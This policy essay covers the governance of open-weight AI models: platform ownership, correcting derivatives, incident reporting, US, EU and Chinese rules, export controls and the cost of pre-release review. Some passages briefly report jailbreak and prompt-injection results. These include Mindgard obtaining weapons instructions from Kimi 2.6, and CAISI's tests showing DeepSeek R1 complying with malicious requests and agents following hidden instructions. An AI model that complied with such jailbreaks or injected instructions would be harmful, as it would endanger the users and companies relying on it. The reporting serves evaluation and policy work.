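Payment companies changed Civitai's rules from outside, but an owner can change a platform's rules directly. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain employees. On 4 December the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators allowed it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries do not necessarily lead to a lawsuit.

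In its announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would support open models "from every model builder", and that developers could build on the platform and deploy through it with any chips, cloud companies and software they choose. Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make the models run fastest on its own chips.

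The promises also depend on who runs Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who made them, left as chief executive on 12 November, which raised doubts about the company's commitment to open models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would carry on regardless. Huang returned on 1 December after Nvidia's board reinstated him.

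Hugging Face can be a checkpoint only if it can refuse models, while Nvidia's promises are about access and competition. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when people run more open models. It is also the platform's largest contributor, with more than 500 models. If a Hugging Face owned by Nvidia removed a rival's model as unsafe, the rival could reasonably suspect a commercial motive, and if it left a dangerous model up, critics could suspect that chip sales were the reason. Published criteria, written reasons for each removal and an appeal to someone outside Nvidia would help in both cases.

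Hugging Face has never been impartial either, since it makes its money from a popular platform. A richer owner could pay for more moderators and testing, and Nvidia says it will help improve safety and model evaluation.

### Why a correction doesn't reach the derivatives

Someone who maintains a private fork of a program can usually fix a fault by applying the few lines that upstream changed. Model developers fix a fault by training the model further, which changes weights throughout the network, so people who have built on the old weights must redo some of their work to get the fix.

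| Derivative | What its maker has to do to adopt the correction |
|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Compress the corrected weights again |
| Adapter | Attach it to the corrected model, test it, and retrain it if it works badly |
| Full fine-tune | Repeat the fine-tuning from the corrected model, or combine the two sets of changes and test the result |
| Merge | Get corrected versions of the affected parents, then merge again |

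Combining a modifier's fine-tuning with the developer's later correction takes little compute but is unreliable. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model. The fine-tuning raises it to 0.53, and the developer's correction to the original model lowers it to 0.48. Adding both changes gives 0.51. The modifier can't tell from that number whether the fault is gone or whether the fine-tuned behaviour remains, so the combined model needs testing for both.

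The correction also has to pass through every generation of derivatives. If the makers of the two fine-tunes behind most of the Granite 3.1 family didn't adopt it, every model descended from those fine-tunes would keep the fault unless its own maker started again from IBM's corrected version. Most people who publish a derivative don't keep maintaining it, and someone who removed a safeguard on purpose doesn't want it repaired.

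### Warnings, retirement and incident reports

Software projects have a routine for telling users about a dangerous fault. Dries Buytaert, who founded the website-building software Drupal, describes its version in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Someone reports a fault privately, and the security team keeps it quiet while preparing a fix. The team then publicly advises site owners to upgrade, giving them a fair chance to do so before attackers act.

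For models, only parts of this routine exist. Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face, but the report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That suits a complaint about a missing licence, but a person who reported a backdoor's trigger this way would tell attackers at the same time as the developer. Hugging Face also accepts reports by email, which avoids the problem if its staff can reach the developer.

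Developers don't always respond to reports of weaknesses in their models. The security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in a week and obtained instructions for making weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot, but Moonshot had not replied to it or to CBS News by the time CBS reported the case. Even a quick response would have fixed only Moonshot's own service and later downloads.

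Developers also have only partial control over retiring an open model. The provider of a closed model can switch off an old version, but the developer of an open one can link to a newer model from the old model's page and ask hosting companies to stop serving the old one. Copies on private machines keep working, and their users may never see the link.

A useful advisory for a model would list the hashes of the affected files, describe the fault and name the known derivatives. The list of derivatives would be incomplete because many models are released without a record of their parent models, though fingerprints could identify some of the missing ones. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database record harm after it happens. They can alert developers to a pattern, but an incident involving a private copy may leave no trace of which weights were used.

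### Companies that run models for others

Serving companies are better placed to see misuse because customers send them every request. They can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer makes, filter answers and close accounts. A developer whose weights run on another company's servers can't do any of this. Hugging Face's 2024 submission also lists drawbacks of these controls: users can often get around a block, false alarms lock out honest researchers, and collecting people's requests creates privacy risks.

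This checkpoint is more useful for the largest models. Even heavily compressed, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes. Few people own machines that can hold it, so most will pay a serving company, but they can also rent the hardware. A processor with 141 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H200, would hold about a tenth of the files. Rented servers commonly have eight of these processors, so a user would need two servers. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the 16 processors would cost $48 an hour. The company renting out the servers can see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but normally can't see what the model is doing.

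Companies that host open-weight models can catch careless or poorly funded misuse of the largest ones. A group with a modest budget and some technical skill can run those models without a hosting company, and anyone with a good laptop can do the same with smaller ones.

Competition among serving companies also weakens their control over who uses a model. Several of them offered Kimi K3 from its first day, so a customer banned by one could try another, unless a marketplace such as OpenRouter refused the customer for all of them. Licence terms like GLM-5.3's security review only affect serving companies that comply with them.

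### Dividing the duties

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, tried to divide these duties in 2024. It held a workshop with GitHub that April and published the results as *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. The document assigns 15 measures to developers, modifiers, hosting services and application developers. It gives developers most of the preventive work, such as filtering training data, writing guidance and testing for misuse, which can include fine-tuning a model for harm.

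The Partnership on AI uses intimate images made without consent as an example. The right-hand column compares its division with what has happened.

| Actor | What it can do, according to the Partnership on AI | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Screen the training data and add content filters | Stability AI trained its first Stable Diffusion model on poorly filtered web data, and users could switch off its filter |
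| Modifier | Add content filters | Some made adapters specifically to produce such images |
| Hosting service | Enforce rules on models made for this purpose | Civitai banned models of real people, and users moved copies to Hugging Face |
| Application developer | Add detection and a way for users to report abuse | Some built "nudifier" apps to create the images |

Asking modifiers and application developers to prevent harm achieves nothing when they are the ones causing it. The Partnership on AI itself warns that responsibility shared among many actors can be neglected.

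Companies have since adopted several of the measures, though possibly for other reasons. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by training it to cause harm, Thinking Machines brought in outside testers, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Measures that apply after release have advanced less. The 2024 document listed some actors' roles in incident reporting and in retiring models as needing further exploration, and Mindgard's unanswered report to Moonshot suggests that they still do.

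### Should responsibility follow control?

Buytaert thinks the debate about open weights focuses too much on the release decision. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions someone gave the surrounding software. That person could have required human approval or kept a backup. Buytaert would therefore hold developers responsible for testing and release, hosting platforms for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

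He once wanted something like the US drug regulator for software, but now prefers the way governments regulate cars, where each rule applies to whoever controls a particular choice. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer who later causes an accident.

The argument works well for a company that connects a model to its customer records, because the company is identifiable, chose the permissions and can be sued. It works less well when nobody downstream can be held to account. Someone who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and attacks a hospital from a rented server is the modifier, product builder and user at once. The law can punish that person if the police find them, but no other downstream actor had a chance to intervene. The uploaders on Hugging Face are a milder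 case. They used generic names to hide their models, and the platform left their accounts open even after journalists had identified them.

In these cases, Buytaert's own principle places responsibility on the developer, as the last identifiable party who could have changed the outcome. Experience with image models supports this. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 behind its own servers in 2022 and filtered its training data, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to make intimate images of particular individuals. Stable Diffusion was published with open weights that year, and its derivatives became effective tools for making such images. The comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from that of closed access, but the developer controlled both.

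The supply of sexually explicit video models is also concentrated. Kamachee and colleagues found that Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of search hits for these models on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41% of hits for other video models. Search hits are a rough measure, and much explicit material doesn't depict real people, but a few developers' choices about training data could still affect a large share of what modifiers later produce.

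Buytaert accepts that a release can be the last moment of meaningful control, and would let governments block a release in exceptional cases. They would need clear evidence that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking publication would meaningfully reduce the danger. He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, so fraud and abuse would not qualify. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would.

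He sets a high standard partly because only the largest laboratories might be able to comply with heavy rules. His comparison with existing tools has the same weakness as marginal risk, since each release makes the next one look less significant. It also puts the burden of proof on people who lack the evidence. Before publication, only the developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, unless it gives someone else the weights.

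## What can governments require, test or build?

A government can require developers to let outsiders test a model before its weights are public. It can also test models after publication, restrict who hosts or buys them, or pay for open models itself. The United States, the European Union and China use these powers differently, but none requires developers to get official approval before publishing weights.

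### American advice and the 2026 review

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised the Biden administration not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government first collect evidence, then evaluate it, and act only if the risks justified action. Collecting evidence would include standard methods for testing and auditing models, which the government could make compulsory if appropriate. NTIA also expected tests of closed models to show what open ones might soon be able to do.

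That warning period is now fairly short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A government that watches closed models can use those months to prepare, but only if it has already decided what evidence would make it act, and NTIA put off setting those thresholds.

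The Trump administration also chose a voluntary approach in its executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, signed on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*).

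On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework to staff from the large AI companies but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes it from the accounts of people briefed on the meetings. During a review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access, and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. At the meetings, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the final version, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

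### Which open models did the White House leave out?

Press reports from that week describe the exemption for open-weight models differently. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it applied to models from American companies, while *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reported that it applied to Chinese ones. Both are probably right, because Axios' sources said the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, which would exempt any model with public weights, whatever the developer's nationality. Confirming this would require the framework's text, which is unpublished.

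The exemption made little practical difference for Chinese models. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. American companies take part to stay on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot and Alibaba have much less reason to seek that.

The exemption may also have been temporary. At the same August meeting, officials said they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). A week later, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level ability, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The change does not appear to have been announced by early December.

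The public can't easily tell what the review has covered either. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process productive. Meta might also have requested a review of Muse Spark Open in October, but it would not have had to disclose that.

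Review before release matters most for open-weight models, which are left out, because the 30 days may be the last chance to act on what the testers find. But the order gives the government no power to stop a release, so a developer could learn the results and publish the model anyway.

The administration's later agreement with the industry doesn't fill this gap. On 29 September six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its commitments, which include internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment. A developer of open weights can monitor its own service but not the copies that others run. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced further steps on 3 December. The companies would hire outside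 auditors by the end of the year and aim for board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Its summary has no separate commitment on published weights.

### The July letter and the case for equal treatment

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights acknowledged that such models have "real and distinct risks". CBS News quotes their argument that open models help defenders find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The companies also warned that premature restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. Their case is stronger against a ban than against testing, because a 30-day review would delay defenders' access without preventing it.

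Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times, which called the August exemption a setback for him. Compulsory reviews would apply to Anthropic too, but delay would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a rival whose main attraction is an early, free release. Nvidia, which signed, sells the chips that people need to run open models. These commercial interests don't prove either side wrong, but they are a reason to look for support from people who sell neither models nor chips.

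An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that there is no reason to exempt them from rules on reducing risk, because their ordinary use can also cause foreseeable harm. Developers of both open and closed models would have to reduce such risks to acceptable levels. This is harder for open-weight developers, who can't rely on filters or account bans. If "acceptable" means that a model must be safe with its safeguards removed, some models could pass review as closed products but fail as open-weight releases.

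Critics of regulation expect that difference to help the closed laboratories. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government favouritism towards one type of model more dangerous than the security risks of open weights, and thinks leaders of closed laboratories have amplified fears about their competitors. Its article wrongly attributes the July attack on Hugging Face to Claude, but its argument about favouritism doesn't depend on that. The critics' worry is reasonable, since large companies can more easily spare lawyers and engineers for a review. But a rule limited to models above a stated level of ability would exempt most small developers.

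Secrecy makes the criticism more persuasive. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a left-right coalition wanted the White House to publish the AI review framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The largest closed laboratories therefore knew the rules before potential competitors did.

Others think the exemption hurts closed laboratories. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said a closed-only scheme "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that such a scheme could help Chinese open-source companies. Publishing the procedure would partly address both complaints, even if the benchmark questions stayed secret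 so that developers couldn't train on them.

### Testing models after release

The Commerce Department also has a small testing centre that can examine Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called CAISSI, a name that includes "super intelligence".

CAISI published its first major evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Testers also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models.

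The second result matters more to companies that want to use the model, because those that connect it to their email and files need to know how easily outsiders can hijack it. The tests could help a company decide whether to use the model, but DeepSeek had already published the weights.

N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, says that CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped releasing its research. In August, Congress began to ask why it had stopped. CAISI had assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, but the public apparently got no official American results on GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability caused more concern. Staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer contact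 with the president will bring more money and attention.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A bipartisan draft bill from June would authorise ten times as much for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and establish the centre in law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre's guidelines would still be voluntary, but large developers would have to report critical safety incidents. Congress would have to pass the bill and then provide the money before any of this took effect.

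The House is also considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, which passed a subcommittee on 1 September. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to the use of American open models and work with companies to remove them (Rep. Gabe Evans's office, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the department would also have to warn the public regularly about risks from models made by "foreign adversaries", and calls this a double standard. Security testing would be more credible if the department published the same tests for American models, including ones it promotes.

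### The European Union: an exemption with limits

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document how they built a model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models.

A developer of an open-source model is exempt from the first two if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or require large companies to get separate permission, but reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses may be acceptable. The security review that Z.ai added to GLM-5.3's licence for large companies that serve the model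 would therefore be hard to fit within the exemption, even though Z.ai presented it as a safety measure.

The exemption disappears if the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate the number for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, the estimate counts only the active ones. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. Later reinforcement learning adds to the total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable abilities.

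Developers above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce those they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter decide in advance how much risk they will accept and report their assessment to the Commission's AI Office before release. This is close to having written release criteria and letting a public body see the evidence, although each company sets its own limits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

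### When does a modifier become a provider?

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier who takes on these duties has to document only the change, including any new training data.

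R1 1776, Perplexity's version of DeepSeek R1 without the political censorship, shows how high this threshold is. DeepSeek trained the underlying base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/60,000 of the threshold.

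The rule is a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork meant for laboratories, but it measures computing power, and a modification's danger depends on what it changes. Removing a model's safeguards can take even less computing than Perplexity's correction, so someone who does this and publishes the result would normally not become a provider. Other laws may still punish the harm that follows. The Commission could lower the threshold, but one low enough to cover removing safeguards would also cover almost every hobbyist.

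### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce risks or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

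A recall order mostly comes too late once the weights are published, though a fine might still make the developer more careful with its next model. The power to demand documents and test models is more useful, especially if the Commission gets the developer's assessment before the weights are published.

The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission's guidelines count a public download as an offer. A Chinese company that publishes on Hugging Face therefore has the same duties as Mistral, though it would be harder to collect a fine from a company with no European staff or sales. Developers can also exclude Europeans. Meta does not license Llama 4, whose models process images as well as text, to individuals or companies based in the EU, though Europeans may use products that others build with it. Under the guidelines, a company that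 puts such a model into a product for the European market can become responsible for the model itself.

### China: guidance and rules for services

A national cybersecurity standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026 (version 3.0). The first version warned that flaws in a base model spread to the models others build from it. The 2025 version treated open release as a risk in itself, partly because it could help criminals train malicious models. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but Chinese regulators often draw on such documents when they write binding rules.

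China's binding rules focus on services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. They clearly cover Moonshot's chatbot in China, but they were not written for developers who only publish weights for download. Chinese authorities, like those in the United States, have more direct control over the services a company runs than over the weights it releases.

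Export law could change that. In July 2026, Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology that would include open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). China has used this kind of law before. In 2020, when the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. But Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, so any restrictions have evidently not stopped the largest releases. In September, Global Times contrasted China's openness with American technology blockades.

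Restrictions in China would affect users elsewhere far more than most countries' own rules could. If Beijing stopped its laboratories from publishing models, existing copies would remain in use, but companies in Europe and the United States would lose their main source of new open models. If Beijing acted for commercial or strategic advantage instead of safety, the models it held back might not be the most dangerous ones.

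### Why a national rule reaches only some publishers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export control rule that required licences for the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the rule's broad exclusion for models with public weights. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because restricting them would have achieved little. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models under control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

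In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to a Lawfare article that calls the order the first American export control on a model instead of on chips. Z.ai had presumably prepared its release before the order, but foreign customers who had just lost access to Anthropic's models could download GLM-5.2.

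Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. There are several possible chokepoints, but none covers everyone.

| Where a US rule could apply | Who would have to obey | Who would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing American weights | Meta, Nvidia and other US developers | Developers in China, France and elsewhere |
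| Exporting advanced chips | Chip sellers, and so indirectly foreign developers | Developers with enough chips already, or with other suppliers |
| Hosting foreign weights in the US | American cloud and serving companies | Foreign hosts and people with private copies |
| Buying for the government | Agencies and their contractors | Private companies and individuals |

The first option is the only one that can keep a dangerous American model's weights from becoming public. Critics in Just Security argue that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access without preventing misuse at home. They prefer to judge each model separately. Restricting a model would be easier to justify if it had exceptional abilities than if people could replace it with a Chinese one the same day.

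The other options can still affect which models most people use, even if they don't affect which models exist. In 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, Axios reports. It has also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed organisations. Either measure would encourage cloud companies to drop a model, as payment companies encouraged Civitai to remove models of real people, but would do little to stop a capable attacker with a private copy.

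The cost of banning Chinese models would fall on ordinary users. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports on a November study by two House committees of why American companies depend on Chinese models. In August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through their APIs, although the study didn't calculate the cost of running models privately. A ban would also raise the question of whether American derivatives of Chinese models count as Chinese, since Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5.

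Some users take precautions without a ban. The food-delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it treats models' proposed actions as untrusted, checks the hashes of model files, and accepts only secure file formats. Uren finds the study vague about the specific security risks of Chinese models and thinks its best recommendation is that the United States build its own open-weight alternatives.

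### Public bodies as builders

Switzerland has built a fully open language model through two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL. They announced the model in July 2025 and released it as Apertus on 2 September, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, and its training data, code and checkpoints are available for inspection. The universities trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer, using about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. By the estimate used above, training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

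Publishing Apertus was part of the project's purpose from the start, so the universities mainly had to decide when the model was ready. Like Z.ai with GLM-5.3, they announced an approximate release date before they had finished. They took a much smaller risk than Z.ai, because Apertus was far from the frontier and outsiders could examine much more of the work. To allow for corrections after release, the developers advised users to download an updated filter every six months, which removes personal data from the model's output when people have asked for its deletion. Users have to install the filter themselves, but it doesn't require new weights.

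The US government has awarded a grant to a private non-profit to build open models for scientific research. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia committed $77 million to a project led by Ai2, which develops the OLMo models. Ai2 still decides when each model is ready. The Department of Energy has since started its own Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models.

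Public funding lets a government influence a release without requiring developers by law to get permission. Hedlin proposes that the US government set objective standards for performance and safety and promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models meet them. The government would take no shares in the companies and pay only on delivery. He thinks it would need to commit tens of billions of dollars, partly because open-weight developers report difficulty raising money for models they give away. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes legal protection from antitrust claims instead.

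Such a prize would give developers public criteria before they trained a model and a strong reason to meet them. But a developer that discovered a danger the criteria had missed would lose the prize money by withholding the weights. The government would also have a reason to be lenient, since it would want an American alternative to Kimi and Qwen. One body would need to set the safety standard and another to run the competition, and CAISI would need much more than $10 million a year to do its part.

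Other critics object to the state becoming a major supplier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, believes open weights discourage investment in frontier models and could lead to governments providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value and argues for a mixture of open and proprietary models. Apertus does not yet test Ball's prediction, because it is much smaller than the leading commercial models and few companies would choose it over them for demanding work. A public model strong enough to compete would need far more money, and releasing it would raise the same safety questions as releasing a private one.

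## What would shared review cost, and why would a developer accept it?

Anyone who reviews open-weight models before release, whether a foundation, a government institute or a group of companies, needs staff and computing power, and the developer has to wait during the review. Published evaluations allow a rough estimate of the resources needed and the length of the delay.

### The workload of a review body

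Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of evaluated systems in which it labels at least 11 models released between 28 May 2025 and 20 April 2026 as open-weight, or about 12 a year. The real number is higher, because the table has no label for some models, such as GLM-5.1, and developers published at least nine other prominent open-weight models between June and November 2026. The estimate below therefore uses both 12 and 24 models a year.

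The closest thing to a unit for estimating the cost of shared review is a hacking evaluation. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model made five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also made ten attempts to take over a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens each, for a total of at most 1.9 billion tokens per model. One attempt on the network cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, so both tests together would cost under $900 if tokens cost the same in each.

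The British institute and its American counterpart have also shown that they can work quickly. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and CAISI (2026) published the two institutes' joint assessment a week later, four days before the weights were due to be released. The institutes called the assessment preliminary. It covered only hacking, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

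Neither publication gives the number of people who did the work, so the staff numbers here are assumptions, as are the length of a full review and its computing budget. That budget is at the low end of the millions of dollars that OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker spending on gpt-oss. A working year is 44 weeks and costs $300,000 per person.

| | Quick review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
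| Subjects | Hacking, tested through the developer's API | Hacking, biology, hidden behaviour and a worst-case fine-tuning test |
| Time per model | 1 week, as for Kimi K3 | 6 weeks (assumed) |
| Staff per model | 5 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) |
| Computing per model | About $1,000 | $1 million (assumed) |
| Staff for 12 models a year | 1.4 | 33 |
| Yearly cost for 12 models | $0.4 million | $22 million |
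| Yearly cost for 24 models | $0.8 million | $44 million |

A full review of 12 models would cost more than twice the American centre's current budget of $10 million, but well under the roughly $100 million that the draft bill in Congress would authorise. The estimate excludes derivatives, which no body of this size could examine one by one.

Releases also arrive in clusters. If each of the 11 models in Epoch AI's table had started a six-week review on its release date, reviewers would never have had more than two at once. With three-month reviews, they would have had four at several points in the winter and spring. A body that falls behind may lose all its influence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require evaluation before release but let a developer publish if the government centre missed its deadline. It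 concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as the centre's capacity allowed.

### What a delay costs the developer

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January; its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis index. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind in hacking. The table compares possible delays with these gaps.

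| Measure | Gap | Two-week review | Three-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | 4 months | 11% of the gap | 75% |
| UK AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | 7–11% | 43–75% |
| Raschka's measure for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 22% | 142% |

The two-week delay Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3 is a small handicap. A three-month delay would turn a four-month gap into a seven-month one. That is about where open models stood in 2025, when UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking.

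Rival open models are a more immediate problem for the developer. Z.ai published GLM-5 on 11 February 2026 and GLM-5.1 on 7 April, 55 days later. Moonshot took 83 days to go from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6. If Z.ai had put GLM-5 through a three-month review while Moonshot skipped one, GLM-5's weights would have come out in mid-May, after K2.6 and after Z.ai's own next model was ready, and few people would have built on them.

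A developer can reduce this loss by selling access during the review. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, and during that time no other company was competing to serve the model. A delay like this mostly hurts users who need the weights themselves, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside server.

A six-week review is probably near the limit of what a developer would accept voluntarily, since it is shorter than the interval between versions at the fastest companies. It would still take up a third of Epoch AI's four-month gap.

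### When one developer doesn't take part

Suppose four developers finish similar models on the same day. Three accept a three-month review, but the fourth publishes after two weeks. Anyone, including attackers, can then use a model with similar abilities, and the other three reviews can no longer prevent that.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much each participant matters. It models the arrival of a substitute as random, with a constant chance of appearing in any given week, and shows that the rates from independent sources add up. Suppose each of four rivals would take two years on average to publish an equivalent of a withheld model. The first equivalent would then appear after six months on average. If one rival agrees to hold back, the average wait rises to eight months. With two it is 12 months, and with three it is 24. The first rival to agree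 adds two months and the third adds a year, so a partial agreement produces much less delay than a full one, and the last holdout has great influence over the result.

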